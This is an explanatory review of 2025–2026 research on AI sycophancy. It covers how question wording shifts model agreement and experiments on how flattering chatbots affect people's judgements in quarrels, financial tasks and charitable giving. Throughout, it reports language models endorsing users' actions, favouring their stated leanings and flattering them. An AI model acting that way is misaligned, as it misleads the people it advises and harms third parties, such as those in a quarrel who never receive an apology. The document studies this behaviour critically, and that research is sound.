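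With the first form of the question, adding "right?" tended to make older models agree more and newer ones agree less. The effect went from +4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 for Claude 3 Haiku to −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Another of Parikh's tests suggests that this trend doesn't reflect growing resistance to users who want confirmation. When the user said "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less than usual after "right?" and 48 points more after "I've settled on".

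Both wordings reveal the same preference, so the newer models seem to react to the form of the request rather than to what the user wants. Parikh notes that training against such requests could produce this pattern, but he can't establish the cause. In four openly published training pipelines, he found that the gap between "maybe?" and "right?" appeared only after the models learned to act as assistants.

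The direction of the "right?" effect also depends on the question used for comparison. Compared with "Should I go with Luna?", 81 models agreed significantly less when the user added "right?" and none agreed significantly more. Compared with a question that named both options, 14 agreed less and 12 agreed more. If a test uses only one neutral question, the choice of that question can therefore affect whether models look resistant to leading questions.

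These decisions have no correct answer, and a "no" might be a refusal to choose, so the study measures agreement and doesn't show which wording leads to better advice. Sounding unsure and announcing a decision both increase agreement, which suggests that users can't rely on tone to get an independent opinion. *SWAY* (2026), which Parikh cites, found that the more commitment a user expresses to a view, the further models' answers shift towards it.

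Leaving out the user's view is more promising. To illustrate the possible benefit, suppose the model from the opening example reaches one impartial finding on each question, and this finding is right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that in each new conversation the model has a separate 50 per cent chance of ignoring the finding and agreeing with whatever view the user states.

| How she asks | Her belief afterwards | How often she is right |
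|---|---|---|
| She doesn't ask | 0.60 | 60% |
| She states her own view | 0.72 or 0.14 | 75% |
| She states each view once, in separate conversations | 0.93, 0.60 or 0.14 | 75% |
| She states each view three times, in separate conversations | 0.93, 0.60 or 0.14 | 86% |
| She hides her view | 0.93 or 0.14 | 90% |

A listener can find out whether to rely on the model's answer by asking in two separate conversations and stating a different view in each. If the model gives the same answer both times, it must have contradicted her once, so that answer is its impartial finding. If it agrees with her both times, she knows she has learned nothing about which view is right. Asking again in the same conversation would work less well, because the conversation would show which view she stated first.

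Hiding her view works best, but an assistant with a memory of earlier conversations may already have a record of it. She may also reveal it without meaning to. Batista and Griffiths cite research by Leung and Urminsky on search engines, where people looking for information about caffeine often type "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects". They don't recognise the slant in such a query or correct for it when they read the results.

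## Do people decide worse after sycophantic advice, and do they want more of it?

Two large experiments from 2026 made different comparisons, so their results are compatible even though they seem to give opposite answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared flattering AI with critical AI. It found that people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering chatbot were surer they were right and less willing to make amends. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared ordinary AI with no AI. It found that a chatbot that favoured people's leanings still drew their choices away from those leanings. Where the comparisons overlap, flattery had an effect in the same direction in both studies.

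### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models on three sets of requests. They measured how often a reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that explicitly took a position.

| What the user sent | Humans endorsed it | Models endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice (3,027) | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong (2,000) | 0% | 51% |
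| Statements about harmful or dishonest actions (6,560) | No figure | 47% |

The paper reports that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did, but the 49 must be percentage points. The gaps in the three rows are 48, 51 and 47 points, counting the missing human figure as zero, and they average about 49. A ratio can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate is zero, and on general requests the models endorsed users more than twice as often as humans did. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* repeats the 49% figure in its text, but a caption gives gaps of 38 to 55 percentage points on the general requests.

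The zero follows from how the researchers picked the posts. A model that made errors in both directions, without flattering anyone, would also sometimes clear a poster whom the Reddit users had blamed, so some of the 51 per cent may not be flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study, adds that the models had to give one of two verdicts on these posts and could not answer "partly". On the other two sets, most replies took no explicit position, so the researchers left them out of the count. For the general requests, the median model had only 885 replies that could be counted.

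On the Reddit posts, endorsement also varied by model, from 18 per cent for Google's Gemini to 79 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen. The tests ran from March to August 2025, so they provide no direct evidence about models released since.

### Discussing a quarrel with a flatterer or a critic

Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophantic replies affect people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel adapted from a Reddit post. Other Reddit users had blamed the post's author, and participants read a reply that either agreed with those users or took the participant's side. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model was instructed to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

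Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows how much the flattered group's ratings differed from the criticised group's.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
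| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of the criticised group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of the flattered group. Neither the style of the reply nor the label made a detectable difference to either rating, although people trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI. The warning label that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had a similar result.

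Whether the flattered participants judged *worse* depends on who was right in the quarrel. In the imagined quarrels, they judged worse if the Reddit users' verdict was right. Nobody knows who was right in the real quarrels, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous disputes.

The live conversations do show that people were easy to sway. Each chatbot's verdict was fixed before the conversation began, so it gave no information about who had been right. A listener who knew this would have ignored the verdict, as she would ignore a babbling advisor. The participants didn't know, and the two groups ended up a point apart. Some of that difference may have come from the chatbots' arguments rather than their verdicts, because the critical replies were more likely to mention the other person's point of view.

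The experiments can't show how much of the gap flattery caused, because every participant received advice. After the live conversations, the criticised group rated themselves at about 4.2 and the flattered group at about 5.2. If people would have rated themselves at 5.2 without advice, criticism caused the whole gap; if 4.2, flattery did. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

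### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment included a group that received no advice. They gave 1,510 people in the United States ten tasks each, drawn from a set of 30 that other economists had put together. The tasks included splitting savings between a safe account and a share fund, working out a tax bill, and deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Most of the tasks had real money at stake.

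Each participant first said which way they were leaning, for example towards giving little or giving a lot. In about a third of the tasks, they then decided without talking to a chatbot. In the others, they first talked to one for about three minutes, starting with a message that stated their leaning. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Its ordinary version had instructions to be friendly and brief, and a more flattering version also had instructions to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

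The ordinary version was already sycophantic. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a given consideration to users whose leaning that consideration supported than to users leaning the other way.

The choices of people who leaned up and people who leaned down moved closer together. They should have moved apart if the chatbot had pushed people further in the direction they were leaning. The table gives the distance between the two groups in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the usual spread of choices in a task among people without a chatbot.

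| | Considerations that supported the leaning | Distance between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More flattering chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the distance, or 0.22 standard deviations. The more flattering one had no clear effect compared with no chatbot. The estimate for the ordinary chatbot was in the direction of convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, but it was statistically significant in only 10, even by a lenient standard. By that standard, choices moved apart in only one task, naming a price for two bags of coffee.

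Part of the 0.22 effect may come from how Conlon and Schwardmann scored choices. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so anyone who changed their mind had to switch to the other one, and even random wavering would bring the groups closer together. When they instead measured how certain people were of those choices, the effect fell to between 0.13 and 0.14, which is still too large to put down to chance.

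People's choices can also converge without improving. A person who leaned towards giving the stranger most of her $3, and then gave less, has moved closer to other people's choices but hasn't necessarily decided better by her own standards. Only seven of the tasks had a correct answer. In those, the ordinary chatbot reduced the average error modestly, by 0.12 standard deviations.

### What the experts expected

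Before publishing, Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers recruited through the mailing lists of societies for experimental economics, decision research and human–computer interaction. Of these, 84.7 per cent correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. But 82.3 per cent thought that a sycophantic chatbot would make choices diverge, and only 10 per cent predicted a convergence as large as the one in the experiment.

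Most of the experts who predicted that the chatbot would bring people's choices together thought obvious flattery would backfire and make people reconsider. If that were right, more flattery should have produced more convergence, but it produced less. Only six of the 249 experts predicted both that choices would converge and that sycophancy would work against this.

Conlon and Schwardmann favour the explanation that the chatbot was informative as well as flattering. More than a third of the considerations it raised went against the user's leaning, and those were probably the ones the user had thought about least. Their data support this. The more one-sided the chatbot's arguments in a task, the less people's choices converged, and tasks in which people took longer to decide showed no more convergence than others. Random wavering would not explain why answers became more accurate.

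They also suggest that people may discount the flattery, as the informed listener in the theory does. The evidence on this is mixed. People who used AI at least weekly moved away from their leanings by about 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the others, as we would expect if they had learned to discount its praise. But people who listed sycophancy among their worries about AI moved no further than those who didn't.

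### Where the two studies agree

Cheng and colleagues compared one chatbot with a more flattering one. A similar comparison using Conlon and Schwardmann's data gives a similar result. Switching from the ordinary chatbot to the more flattering one widened the gap between the two groups by 0.18 standard deviations.

Participants' confidence resembled the naive listener's overconfidence even more closely. After each choice, most participants said how sure they were that the right answer lay on one side of a dividing line. The more flattering chatbot made them surer of the side they had first leaned towards, by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chatbot, even though their choices hardly changed. In the tasks with a correct answer, it also made people more certain of their choices than having no chatbot did, and it improved accuracy less than the ordinary version did, if at all. Cheng and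 colleagues also measured how right people believed they were, so part of the conflict between the studies comes from comparing what people believe with what they do.

Neither study shows whether an ordinary assistant leaves people worse off in a personal quarrel than no assistant at all. It may help less there than in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks. A chatbot may be able to calculate a tax bill when the user can't, but all its information about her quarrel comes from her. It can still offer a more detached judgement or remind her of the other person's feelings, though a flattering chatbot rarely mentions those feelings. Her self-image is also at stake, and Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could do more harm in such cases.

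Even when a question has a correct answer, an ordinary chatbot may not help people find it, as the rule-discovery experiment showed. In politics, the evidence is closer to no effect. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues on four divisive issues, in which standard models didn't change people's attitudes, but models instructed to flatter or contradict sometimes did.

### Giving to charity, with a human advisor for comparison

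In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied a decision where flattery could make it easier to be selfish. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisors.

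| Advice from | Average donation |
|---|---|
| Nobody | £30.40 |
| Another person | £28.30 |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the order is the one a critic of sycophancy would predict, and the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Given the spread of the donations, talking to the chatbot could have lowered them by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1.

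The donation study also provides a fairer comparison between models and people. Maier and colleagues object that Cheng and colleagues took most of their human replies from Reddit, where arguing is the norm, although the Reddit result held up when Cheng and colleagues checked it against the judgements of paid online workers. In the donation study, the human and AI advisors had similar instructions and talked to the same kind of people about the same decision. The chatbot approved of what the person planned, openly or by implication, in 87 per cent of conversations, and human advisors did so in 47 per cent. Human advisors challenged people outright in only 3 per cent of conversations, and the chatbot never did.

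When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. This drop of about £60 when there is a user to talk to looks much like the pull towards the listener's own view in the leaning model. It also makes the small effect on donations easier to understand, since advice that has already moved most of the way to what people want gives them little reason to change their minds.

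### Do people want more flattery?

Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic replies in all three of their experiments, rating them 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live conversations, participants who talked to the sycophantic chatbot trusted its competence 8 per cent more and its integrity 9 per cent more, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions.

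Vanity is not the only possible explanation for this. As in the models of reputation, a listener who thinks she is probably right has good reason to think better of an advisor who agrees with her, and after a quarrel she seldom gets evidence that could correct her. Maier and colleagues found a related pattern, in which people who saw their advisor as more sycophantic also saw it as *less* manipulative, whether it was a chatbot or a person.

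Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people want more flattery than ordinary chatbots already provide. After each conversation, people rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 and said whether they would like the same one again in a later task. One of these choices took effect for 1 per cent of participants, so people had some reason to answer honestly.

| Effect on | More flattering instead of ordinary | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
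|---|---|---|
| How useful people found it | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| How enjoyable they found it | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Share who wanted the same chatbot again | −1.5 points | +5.6 points |

The drop in the share of people who wanted the more flattering chatbot again is small and could plausibly be due to chance. But the figures rule out strong demand for extra flattery in these tasks and suggest that people cared more about having a better model.

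Both studies can be right if people like agreement only up to a point. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that called people's behaviour justified with one that called it morally unacceptable, and people were unsurprisingly more willing to consult the first one again. Conlon and Schwardmann took a chatbot that was already agreeable and made it more so. They suggest that existing models may already be close to the amount of flattery that users like best.

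The difference could also come from what people were asking about. Someone who earns a bonus for the right answer wants useful advice, while someone describing a quarrel may partly want comfort. When Conlon and Schwardmann let participants say which tasks they would like to discuss with a chatbot, the participants chose tasks with a correct answer more often than other tasks, and moral tasks less often.

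### What developers stand to gain

Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because the behaviour that distorts people's judgement also makes them return to the model. They don't expect the market to correct this, and propose that regulators require tests of a model's behaviour before its release.

Conlon and Schwardmann are less worried that models will become more one-sided. They sent the opening messages from their 30 tasks to 54 other models from eight companies. All of these models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as the more flattering chatbot in the experiment. Models have become only slightly more one-sided since 2024, and the increase could be due to chance. Even if the trend is real, they would take another ten years to match that chatbot. These comparisons cover only the first reply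 to a short message, so they would not capture any flattery that builds up over a long conversation or comes from an assistant's memory of its user.

A flat trend also means that models have not become noticeably less sycophantic by this measure, despite the attention the problem has received. We would expect this if companies had settled near the level of sycophancy that users prefer, because adding flattery would then gain them nothing and removing it might lose them users. We don't know how many users they would lose, because neither study offered people a non-hostile assistant that agreed with them somewhat less than today's models do.

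Companies can also make a chatbot more flattering than users want, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update of April 2025. But even if a chatbot flattered users exactly as much as they liked, its bad advice in a quarrel would harm the other person too, who doesn't get an apology and never rates the chatbot. This is a stronger argument for outside testing than the claim that users are being exploited, because it holds even if users are getting what they want.

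Tests for sycophancy would need to measure more than how often a model agrees. A test that only counted supportive arguments would have failed the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, even though that chatbot made people more accurate. The same test might have passed a blunter chatbot that taught people less. A better test would compare the decisions of people who used the assistant with those of people who had no advice, separately for money, health and personal disputes.
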